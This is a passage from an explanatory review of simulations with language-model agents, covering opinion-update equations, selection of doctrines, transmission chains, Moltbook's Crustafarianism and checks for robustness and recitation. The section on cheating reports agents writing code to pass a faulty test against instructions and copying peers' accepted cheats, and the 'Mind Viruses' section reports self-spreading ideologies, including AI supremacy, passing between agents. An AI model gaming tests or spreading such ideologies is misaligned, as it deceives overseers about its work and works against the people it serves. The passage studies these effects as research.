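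Another check is to build agents with a known rule and see whether fitting recovers it. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, each update of an agent's stored belief is exactly a Friedkin–Johnsen step. The researchers set how stubborn the agents were, let them communicate in text, and recovered these settings from the text. But the text did not match the stored beliefs exactly. GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, Llama shifted all of them downward, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones. A researcher who had only the text could mistake Llama's downward shift for a shared belief.

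*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) avoids scoring errors by reading an agent's confidence from its next-token probabilities, but agents that communicate in text still have to interpret one another's wording.

### Agents that also receive evidence

The equations so far leave out new evidence. In non-Bayesian social learning, each agent first updates its belief on a private piece of evidence by Bayes' rule, then combines the result with its neighbors' beliefs. (The name refers to the second step, since a fully Bayesian agent would also have to work out what evidence its neighbors had seen.) If μ(θ) is the agent's current belief in hypothesis θ and L(x|θ) is the probability of seeing evidence x if θ is true, the steps are

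ψ(θ) ∝ L(x|θ) μ(θ)

new μ(θ) ∝ the product of ψⱼ(θ)^(aⱼ) over the agent and its neighbors

The weights aⱼ add up to 1, and ∝ means the agent rescales its beliefs so that they also add up to 1. Suppose an agent considers two films equally likely and receives the tag "crime", which is three times as likely for the first film. Its odds become 3 to 1 in favor of the first film. If its only neighbor has odds of 9 to 1 for the same film, and the agent and neighbor have equal weight, the combined odds are √(3 × 9), or about 5.2 to 1.

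In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested this rule on agents that had to identify a film from such tags. Twelve agents chose among *Pulp Fiction*, *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*. In a harder version with 23 agents, *Fight Club* replaced *Jurassic Park*, and some tags were vague or belonged to the wrong film. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a tag, stated its probabilities, saw its neighbors' probabilities and revised its own. All agents ran on gpt-oss-120b.

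Instead of fitting the equation to the discussions, as in the other studies, the researchers estimated L by asking the model about each tag in a new conversation, and they gave all neighbors equal weight. The predicted beliefs still followed the agents' beliefs closely, and the gap between them stayed fairly stable over the 15 rounds. Both ended on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*.

This is a demanding test because the researchers had no numbers to adjust afterward. But the prompts led the agents through the same two steps as the equation. The published curves are also averages of ten runs, which hides differences between runs, and Firsova and colleagues didn't compare the equation with a simpler one. The agents exchanged only probabilities and had no reason to dispute what a tag meant. Followers of rival doctrines often disagree about that, as when one person takes a recovery from illness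 as a miracle and another as a success of medicine. Simulating such a dispute would require a different L for each worldview.

Social learning suggests another explanation for the diagnosis experiment. Suppose two agents each give COVID a probability of 0.5. One gives a cold 0.4 and flu 0.1, and the other gives a cold 0.1 and flu 0.4. Multiplying the beliefs as above, with equal weights, gives 0.5 for COVID and 0.2 each for a cold and flu, which rescale to 0.56 and 0.22. COVID rises above both opening values without an anchor or new evidence, because it is the only diagnosis that both agents consider likely. Pokharel and Dantu compared their rule only with DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's, so beliefs that leave the opening range show that the agents do more than average their beliefs, but not that they have hidden anchors.

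### What a good fit says about people

An equation that predicts the behavior of language-model agents is evidence about those agents under the study's prompts and questions. El and colleagues call any resemblance to human opinion dynamics "a hypothesis for future work." Probine and colleagues warn against using populations of language models as stand-ins for people without separate validation.

The same term in an equation can represent different things in people and agents. A person may return to an old opinion out of loyalty, habit or fear of what the neighbors will think, while an agent may do so because its prompt repeats the opinion every round. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule could describe both, but it can't predict how the person will change after moving to a new town, or how the agent will change after the researcher deletes that line from the prompt.

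Like the classical rules, these equations leave out the content of the messages. They may predict how an existing mix of arguments spreads among similar agents, but they can't predict the effect of an argument nobody has made before, which is often what someone studying a new religion or ideology wants to know.

To learn about people, researchers would have to give them the same questions and ties, fit the equation to their answers and test it on new groups. People might follow an equation of the same form but with different weights. For instance, they might move away from opponents, whereas most of the agents moved toward them. Predictions that used the agents' weights would then be wrong about people, even though the form of the equation was right for both.

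## Letting doctrines compete, change and die out

A religion can spread or die out whether or not its teaching changes. Equations that track each agent's stance on a fixed question can't show this. To follow a doctrine through a population, researchers have to treat it as something agents copy with errors, and see which versions end up with the most copies.

### When opinion change becomes evolution

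*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection: variation, heredity and differential propagation. For doctrines, variation means that agents hold different versions. Heredity, or transmission, means that an agent who adopts a version from another agent ends up with something close to the original. Differential propagation, or selection, means that some versions gain more followers than others because of how they differ, not by luck.

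Much opinion change doesn't meet these conditions. If two agents with stances of 0.2 and 0.8 average them, both end at 0.5, so neither has copied the other and no variation remains. A rumor passed down a single line of agents varies, and each version resembles the last, but no version competes with another, so any trend in the wording must come from the retelling.

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that follows doctrine i, and fᵢ for its fitness, which here means the net number of followers it gains per existing follower in each round. With f̄ for the average fitness, weighted by the shares,

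dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A doctrine's share therefore grows if its fitness is above average. Suppose 20% of agents follow doctrine A and 80% follow doctrine B. In each round, A gains 20 followers for every 100 it has, while B only replaces those it loses. The average fitness is then f̄ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04, and A's share grows by 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.04) = 0.032, or about 3 percentage points per round. The table shows the number of followers in each round.

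| Round | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share following A | 20% | 23% | 38% | 52% | 61% | 91% |

These figures are shares of followers, so A's can rise even while both doctrines lose followers. If A lost 10% of its followers every round and B lost 25%, A's share would follow the same path, because 0.9/0.75 is also 1.2.

Fitness can also depend on how common a doctrine already is. Suppose agents tend to conform, so that A's following is multiplied each round by 1.2 plus A's share, and B's by 1 plus B's share. These factors are equal when A has 40% of the agents. Above that share, A takes over. If A starts at 20%, it falls to 16% after one round and keeps shrinking, even though it would grow faster than B if they had equal followings.

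The equation assumes that followers pass a doctrine on unchanged, so it can predict which doctrine will win but not how that doctrine will have changed by then.

### Stabilizing, diluting and collapsing

To measure both, a researcher needs one test for whether an agent carries a doctrine and another for how much of it the agent believes. An agent might count as a carrier if it calls itself by the doctrine's name or passes on its message. The researcher can then ask every carrier about the original tenets. The table applies both tests to an invented doctrine with five tenets in a group of 100 agents. The cutoffs are arbitrary, but the researcher should choose them before the run.

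| Outcome | Definition | Carriers, start to end | Tenets affirmed per carrier, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing | Both numbers stay within 10% of their level for the last quarter of the run, and return to it after a disturbance | 40 to 41 | 4.6 to 4.5 |
| Diluting | Carriers hold steady or increase, but the number of tenets falls by at least half | 40 to 43 | 4.6 to 1.4 |
| Collapsing | Fewer than 5% of agents remain carriers, and the number doesn't recover | 40 to 2 | 4.6 to 4.4 |

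Both measures must be able to fall, unlike those in *Project Sid* (2024), an early and much larger simulation of a religion. Its 500 agents lived in the computer game Minecraft for two and a half hours, about 200 in six towns and the rest in the countryside. The researchers made 20 agents in one town priests of Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them personalities that made them want to spread it. An agent counted as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster," and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti."

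The number of converts rose throughout the run, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts traveled. But the researchers let agents move only up this scale, so the number could never fall. An agent that mentioned the Spaghetti Monster once, to make fun of it, would have been counted as a convert until the end. The result shows that the topic spread, but not whether any agent believed in the religion.

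The researchers used a better measure for secular fashions in the same simulation. They counted how often keywords such as "eco" or "dance" appeared in agents' goals over time, and the counts rose and fell. Fashions differed between towns, and few caught on in the countryside, where agents met less often. Applying that measure to the religion would have shown whether interest in it lasted.

### What survives retelling

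Agents paraphrase a doctrine as they pass it on. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each agent rewrites the text it receives and passes the new version to the next. In an early 50-agent chain in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story changed in bursts, with little change between them. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared after a few retellings.

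Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3 Flash. They marked 26 pieces of information in a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, then passed the article through a chain of 100 agents and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 pieces (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and little was lost after that. The names of people and places tended to survive, while supporting evidence, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared. In other chains, texts that began with very different degrees of certainty and emotion converged on moderate confidence and a muted tone. When a text contained several competing arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared.

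The researchers caused part of this loss by instructing every agent to share "the important parts" of what it received. That would also explain the plateau, because once a text contains only the important parts, agents have nothing left to cut. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that texts drift toward attractors, which are states that chains approach from different starting points. It also found that the drift depends on the text, the instructions and the model, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Such an attractor is a leaning of the model that affects the message instead of the agent's stance.

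If agents retold a doctrine the way they retold the library article, it would keep its founder's name and lose its qualifications. The doctrine of the Trinity, for example, would lose most of its content, because it consists largely of qualifications.

### Ideologies selected for spread

Agents in a transmission chain have to pass the message on, but those in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) were free to ignore messages. The paper calls an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it spreads because the agents who adopt it pass it on. The ideologies studied included two fairly harmless ones, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

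To find messages that spread well, the researchers had a language model write variants, measured how well each one spread among agents, and used the best as the starting point for the next generation. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. It can show that an ideology is able to spread among AI agents, but not how often one would arise without researchers selecting for it.

They tested the messages in two settings. In one, six agents shared a programming project and one of them carried the ideology. Harmless ideologies spread in most of the models tested, but harmful ones spread in only some. When the carrier could write to just one teammate, the ideology rarely spread beyond that teammate. In the other setting, agents met in pairs and afterward kept only what they had saved from the conversation in their own files, so the ideology could reach the next agent only if it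 was in those files.

Some ideologies spread through ten successive meetings in this second setting and stayed mostly intact. Whether such an ideology gains carriers depends on how many agents each carrier meets. If a carrier has a 25% chance of converting each new agent it meets, it has to meet more than four on average for the number of carriers to rise.

Many other ideologies lost their content as they spread, including some that had done well in tests of only two meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues could see this because they measured spread and belief separately. They counted an agent as a carrier if its files would probably lead it to pass something on, then asked it questions that should reveal the ideology. In these cases, the agents kept recruiting at the same rate while their answers showed less and less of the original belief, which is dilution as defined above. A message about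 the moral rights of AI lost its claim about rights and became a custom of treating other agents as real. A message about American dominance became a technical remark about the computers the agents ran on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. New agents came with a standard description of themselves as helpful assistants, and many merged the ideology with it rather than overwriting it, until the message was largely about being resourceful and useful. Each agent also retold the ideology in its own words, which shortened it and made it easier for agents to accept. Ideologies that agents copied word for word held up better, as one would expect from the need for heredity. Human religions have long used scripture and memorized creeds to preserve their doctrines in the same way.

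Other conditions reduced the spread itself. When messages asked for an action instead of a belief, agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones, mostly because they got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents talked carriers out of the idea. In a small copy of a social network, messages selected in the same way failed to spread by persuasion alone because other posts crowded them out. The researchers conclude that the danger is real but currently limited.

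### Conventions and committed minorities

Some parts of a doctrine matter mainly because they get everyone to do the same thing. For example, a congregation can worship on Saturday or Sunday, as long as its members choose the same day. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how groups settle on a shared choice and what it takes to change it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They used the naming game described earlier, in which paired agents earn points for choosing the same name.

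With 24 agents and ten possible names, every group settled on a single name. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once a convention formed, it normally lasted as long as nobody disturbed it.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents who always used the same alternative name, and looked for the smallest share of the group that could convert everyone else. That share ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Groups preferred one name in each pair, and replacing the preferred name took more committed agents than replacing the other. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the less preferred name switched without any committed agents.

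The 2% figure comes from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, so it represents a single agent. These agents remembered only their last three encounters, while the other models' agents remembered five, and a shorter memory presumably makes an old convention easier to forget. The two ends of the range therefore come from somewhat different experiments.

In theoretical models of human groups, the minority needed to change a convention is between 10% and 40%, and a laboratory experiment with a similar game supports a figure of about 25%. Observations outside the laboratory vary more, from 0.3% for some changes in language to between 30% and 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership. The agents' range includes these human figures, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the range covers almost every possible value. A better parallel is that both populations have a tipping point,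 where a small increase in the minority can decide whether a convention survives.

An agent in this game gives up a name because the name stops earning points, but a believer who thinks the Sabbath is God's command has a reason to keep it even if nobody else does. The experiment therefore applies to the parts of a doctrine that people follow in order to coordinate with each other, and would underestimate how large a minority is needed to change the other parts.

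### Cheating as a norm passed on by example

A norm can also spread when agents see others follow it, without anyone arguing for it. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

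Agents working alone broke this rule in 7% of cases. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters stayed at 12%.

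Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, much as people litter more where others have littered. The large effect of the label supports this. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, which would better explain why they copied rejected cheats. In one experiment, lone agents who saw a cheat as an anonymous piece of code cheated at least as much as those who saw it as a teammate's accepted work. Counts of cheating can't distinguish learning a trick from adopting a norm, although only an agent who had adopted the norm would defend it.

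New agents also inherited little of the cheating. When agents went on to another problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A norm like this spreads fast while agents can see the example, but collapses once they can't. Its spread also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

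### Selection by imitation and by replacement

In the studies described so far, the agents' own responses determined which versions spread better. Two other studies imposed a selection rule to test what it favored.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Each user had one of three language models and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. The models had written strategies for each attitude in advance, as computer code, and these played games in which everyone does better if most cooperate but each player gains by not cooperating. After every generation of games, each user compared results with one random other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

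p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ is the user's own payoff and πⱼ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set β, the strength of selection, to 1. A user who meets someone with an equal payoff copies them half the time, and one who meets someone better off by 0.2 does so 55% of the time.

For small differences in payoff, this rule gives the replicator equation at half speed. Suppose a fifth of users are collective and the selfish ones earn 0.2 more. A random user is collective and meets a selfish one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and is selfish and meets a collective one with the same probability. In these meetings, collective users switch 55% of the time and selfish users 45%, so the collective share falls by 0.16 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.016 in a generation.

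The table gives the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a limited resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

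In groups of 64, selfish setups took over and nearly everybody was worse off. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect the collective attitude because some of them consist entirely of collective users, who do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one out of every 16 groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64. This may be one reason many successful religious movements have been organized in small congregations, but the simulation contained no beliefs, so it could not test that. Users copied others based only on payoff, and the formula left out other influences such as loyalty and the difficulty of switching.

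In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents didn't even imitate one another. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds without communicating. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. Wrong answers cost money in one market, while in another, agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, and accuracy didn't matter. In a neutral condition, the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round. They ran each version ten times.

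| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants | Runs in which one founder's descendants took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 5.1 | Not reported |
| Words cost money | 37% to 10% | 1.3 | 8 of 10 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 6.7 | 0 of 10 |

When words cost money, the prompts of wordier agents died out, leaving a population that was terse and almost always wrong. Nobody had told the agents about the prices, and no agent learned anything or changed its views.

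The neutral runs are needed to interpret the eight takeovers, because in a finite population one founder's descendants eventually take over by luck alone. With 20 agents and random replacement, that takes about 360 replacements on average, and a neutral run had only 50. The number of replacements was nearly the same when words cost money, so selection must have sped up the takeover. If a simulation of rival religions ran for thousands of rounds, a single surviving faith would not prove that selection had occurred without this comparison. The neutral runs also suggest that rewording tends to make prompts more thorough, although that change could be chance.

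Accuracy fell because wordiness and accuracy go together in this model, so selection against wordiness also reduced accuracy. Doctrines can spread together too. If a faith spreads because its members look after one another in epidemics, its dietary laws spread with it, and a historian might find no advantage in the dietary laws themselves.

### Did agents found a religion on Moltbook?

The best-known doctrine among AI agents appeared outside any experiment. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days it had a religion, Crustafarianism, with a theology based on how crustaceans shed their shells.

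*Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes religion on the site as emerging "organically" and counts 50 religious communities among 27,269 agents. Crustafarianism, the most notable, had five tenets, 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about 0.2% of the agents. The study leaves open whether the agents shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes, and suggests that they came from templates in the agents' prompts, coordination among the agents, or both.

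People may also have written the posts themselves, a possibility neither explanation covers. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that a person could post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human from automated posts by their timing. The software that ran most agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas people post when they feel like it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which Li classed as under human influence.

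The founding post of Crustafarianism came from an irregular account. The religion's share of all posts then fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after the site was offline for 44 hours and every agent needed a new login. Li takes this as a sign that the religion depended on people. But fashions normally fade, and most of the others on the site also declined. Tens of thousands of new agents also joined in the meantime, which would have reduced the religion's share even if its believers had posted as much as before.

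The timing method has little independent support. It didn't agree with Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, so its validation rests on the shutdown. Li reports that irregular accounts returned first after the shutdown because people had to log them in again, which contradicts Li's explanation elsewhere that regular accounts later increased because they needed no manual setup.

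Papadopoulos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the religion using a different method. They searched posts up to March 2026 for ideas that agents had passed on to one another, and found no clear case of sustained spread. Crustafarianism came closest, because although one agent wrote most of the posts, others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. Joining could also involve installing software that overwrote the agent's description of itself, so some members may have converted without being persuaded.

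Even a perfect test of whether a person or an agent triggered each post would only partly show who was responsible for the religion. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Moltbook users said they shaped their agents through the prompt, the material they supplied and the limits they set, but left the individual posts to the agent. An agent told by its owner to be a prophet will preach on a regular schedule even though the idea was the owner's. The evidence fits a religion that people started and mostly kept going, with some agents joining in, so it belongs in the study of mixed populations. To show that agents can found a religion themselves, researchers would need to know every agent's prompt and find the doctrine in none of them. Even then, the training text would remain a source, and *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents trained on human knowledge can't show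 how a social institution arises for the first time.

### Is selection on human ideologies similar?

Agents in these studies take up a doctrine because of a message, an example or a payoff, but most people get their religion from their parents. Suppose that in every generation, followers of B have 20% more children than followers of A, and children start out in their parents' faith. A is more persuasive and converts 5% of B's children, while B converts nobody. If each starts with 100 followers, A's have 100 children and B's have 120, six of whom convert to A. A now has 106 followers out of 220, or 48%. Its share keeps falling until it settles at 30%, even though all converts join A. A simulation that consists only of conversations would predict that A eventually converts everyone.

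Researchers could add upbringing by replacing old agents with new ones that inherit a persona, much as Pilgrim and colleagues did with prompts. Institutions are harder to add. A church trains and pays people to keep its teaching the same, and a state can punish those who leave. These practices address the weaknesses found above by improving copying and making switching harder. Agents that dilute an ideology within ten retellings may therefore be a better model of a faith without clergy or scripture than of one with both. Converse also argued that a small minority assembles most belief systems, and selection among a few hundred theologians may work quite differently from selection among their followers.

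People also have interests that affect which beliefs they accept. A landowner has a reason to reject land reform even when convinced that it is fair, and a convert may lose a job or a family. An agent has nothing comparable to lose unless the researcher adds it. Deployed agents are subject to the interests of the people who run them, who keep the prompts that suit their purposes and delete the rest. A doctrine that made agents cheaper to run or more entertaining could spread this way even if no agent found it convincing.

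## Checking that the result does not depend on the setup

A simulation in which one doctrine drives out another involves dozens of choices that no theory of belief dictates, such as whether to write personas as sentences or lists, and which answer to put first. A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to these choices. Researchers also need to check that the agents aren't reproducing a result from their training text, because such a result can persist however much the setup is changed.

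### How a small change grows or fades

In a group, each agent's reply becomes part of what the others read, so a change in one reply can spread. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, so they cooperate throughout. Now suppose rewording the prompt makes the first agent defect in round 1. The second then defects in round 2, the first in round 3, and so on, so ten of the twenty moves change. If the second agent instead retaliates only after two defections in a row, just one move changes.

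Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured such effects. They define the sensitivity of a result to a change in the setup as

S = |Y₁ − Y₀|

where Y₀ is the average outcome with the original setup and Y₁ the average with one thing changed. To find out what interaction adds, they measured S when two language-model agents played each other and when one agent played four simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected, one moved at random and one copied the agent's last move. They averaged the four sensitivities and defined amplification as

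A = S(two agents) − S(programs)

If A is positive, interaction magnified the effect of the change, and if it is negative, interaction dampened it.

Ye and colleagues gave the agents a persona with instructions to maximize their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. They wrote the persona as plain sentences, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran 30 ten-round games with each version. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

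Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with plain sentences and 23.0% of the time with bullets, a fall of 75.2 percentage points. Against the programs, the same change shifted cooperation by 27.1 points on average, so A, the difference between the two shifts, was 48.1 points. The bullets differ slightly in wording from the sentences, but they share nearly every word with the table, and agents with the table cooperated 97% of the time, so layout alone can evidently have a very large effect.

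The table shows how many percentage points cooperation shifted when bullets or a table replaced the sentences.

| Model | Bullets, against programs | Bullets, two agents | Table, against programs | Table, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

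Interaction amplified the effect of bullets in three model families and reduced it in DeepSeek. But it reduced the effect of the table in GPT-5.2 and Claude, so amplification isn't a fixed property of a model. In the earlier version of this experiment, which Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, GPT-5.2 agents playing against the program that always cooperates earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the sentences, which is the whole difference between always cooperating and always defecting. The table made agents exploit the program but not each other, so a researcher who ran only the two-agent game would have thought the table and the sentences were interchangeable.

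These figures may not isolate the effect of interaction. The prompt described the opponent as following a fixed policy in one case and as a model with the same kind of prompt in the other, and the second description is itself a reason to cooperate. Both agents in a pair also received the new format. A cleaner test would keep the prompt the same and have the agent play against another agent's recorded moves.

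### Who talks to whom in an echo chamber

The other experiment repeated the simulation from the section on measurement, in which 100 agents choose whom to repost or reply to. The agents' stances are fixed, so the experiment tests whom they interact with, not whether they change their beliefs. The agents discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues wrote the agents' personas either as bullets, with the stance as a number, or as prose, with the stance in words.

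GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action, such as a reply or a repost, in 99.7% of matched decisions, but often responded to a different agent. With prose, they responded to agents with other stances 5 percentage points more often, and stance assortativity (the tendency to interact with agents of the same stance) ended 0.194 lower. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference in assortativity was only 0.002. DeepSeek agents responded to agents with other stances 7 points less often with prose. A researcher who checked only the kinds of actions agents took would have missed the effect in GPT-5.2.

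Most format changes have a much smaller effect. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open-weight models through five economic and coordination games. Changes that only affected how information was presented altered behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to what agents were told or how the game ran altered it in 56 of 111. But one of the presentation changes, swapping the order of two actions, reduced one model's cooperation by 58 points. *Bias Cascade* (2026) also reports substantial variation between near-identical wordings of a single role instruction. Nobody can reliably predict which details will matter for which model.

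### Agents that may be reciting

Language models are trained on much of the social science that they seem to rediscover. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the naming game, in which groups of agents settled on a shared word. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move was to repeat a successful word. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Agents that agree on a word may therefore be forming a convention or reproducing a textbook result, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which.

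Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, replied that the models had all mistaken it for a two-player game. Always repeating the first successful word works for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different words. They also argued that agents following a script would not let a committed minority overturn an established word. These points make it unlikely that the agents were only carrying out the strategy they had described, but they don't show that the agents' knowledge of such games had no effect.

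Bin Tareaf's results suggest that much of the quick agreement came from a shared preference among the listed names, which has little to do with knowing the game. In that version of the naming game, all agents saw the ten possible names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

Models can often infer a simulation study's goal from its instructions. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested six recent models on the instructions from 576 studies. They identified the goal in 65% of cases overall, 66% for opinion dynamics and 63% for polarization and echo chambers. Older models did so in 51% of cases in an earlier pilot, which used a different set of studies.

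But a model that recognizes an experiment doesn't necessarily reproduce its result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed, even though the task was the textbook version. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed 83% of the time with lines and 39% of the time with invented symbols in their place. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name. A model's knowledge of a study can therefore produce the study's result, but the familiar setup alone didn't do so here, and gpt-oss may have treated the name as an instruction to conform.

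In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), some models recognized a study but did not reproduce its participants' behavior, and one reproduced the behavior without recognizing the study. In *Bias Cascade*, telling models the expected effect did not significantly improve their simulations. So a high recognition rate is a reason to test whether models are reciting the result, but it doesn't show how much of the result is recited.

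### Testing for recitation

| Test | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition question | Asks the model, in a separate conversation, what study the instructions resemble and what result it expects | Recognizing a study is not the same as reciting it |
| Disguise | Changes the names and the cover story but keeps the structure | The model may recognize the structure |
| Invented topic | Has agents discuss a dispute nobody has written about | The model may treat it as a familiar dispute under a new name |
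| Reversed rule | Changes the rules so that they no longer favor the known result | Agents may fail because they misunderstand the new rules |
| Historical model | Uses a model trained only on texts older than the experiment | Such models are still few and small |

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguise works, and point out that a truly new game would need a new theory of human behavior to compare it with. Still, disguise sometimes changes the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a simulation meant to test balance theory, the theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. 60.7% of groups of three were balanced when agents received a list of who was friends with whom, compared with 34.4% when they had to work out the relationships from conversation. The agents given the list often cited the theory in their reasoning, while the others tended to stay friends with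 both sides.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems, because agents that have to guess who is friends with whom will also make more mistakes. But the original result was weak anyway. The study counts three of the four possible patterns as balanced, all except two friendships and one enmity, so 62.5% of groups would be balanced by chance if each pair were equally likely to be friends or enemies.

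*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* uses the Ship of Theseus as its topic because a question without a correct answer removes the pull toward scientific consensus. Agents can still recite existing arguments, since philosophers have debated the ship for two thousand years. An invented dispute would be safer, such as whether a fictional sect should bury its dead facing the river or the hill.

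Reversing a rule is the most informative test, because an agent that recites known results should then behave differently from one that responds to the situation. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Bin Tareaf instead gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so an agent that wanted points should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models moved its threshold correctly. Several moved it only part of the way or in the wrong direction, or never formed one, which looks more like confusion than recitation. One put it where people usually do in the ordinary game.

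In a polarization study, a researcher could pair agents with partners who disagree with them and give the agents a reason to value those partners' advice. If two camps form just as quickly as before, the agents are probably following a familiar story about politics or the model's own leaning.

### How many runs, and what to report

A simulation with 100 agents produces one result per run, not 100. The agents read one another's messages, so their final stances aren't independent. If the stances of agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry as much information as

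n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 9. A single run doesn't even allow the researcher to estimate ρ.

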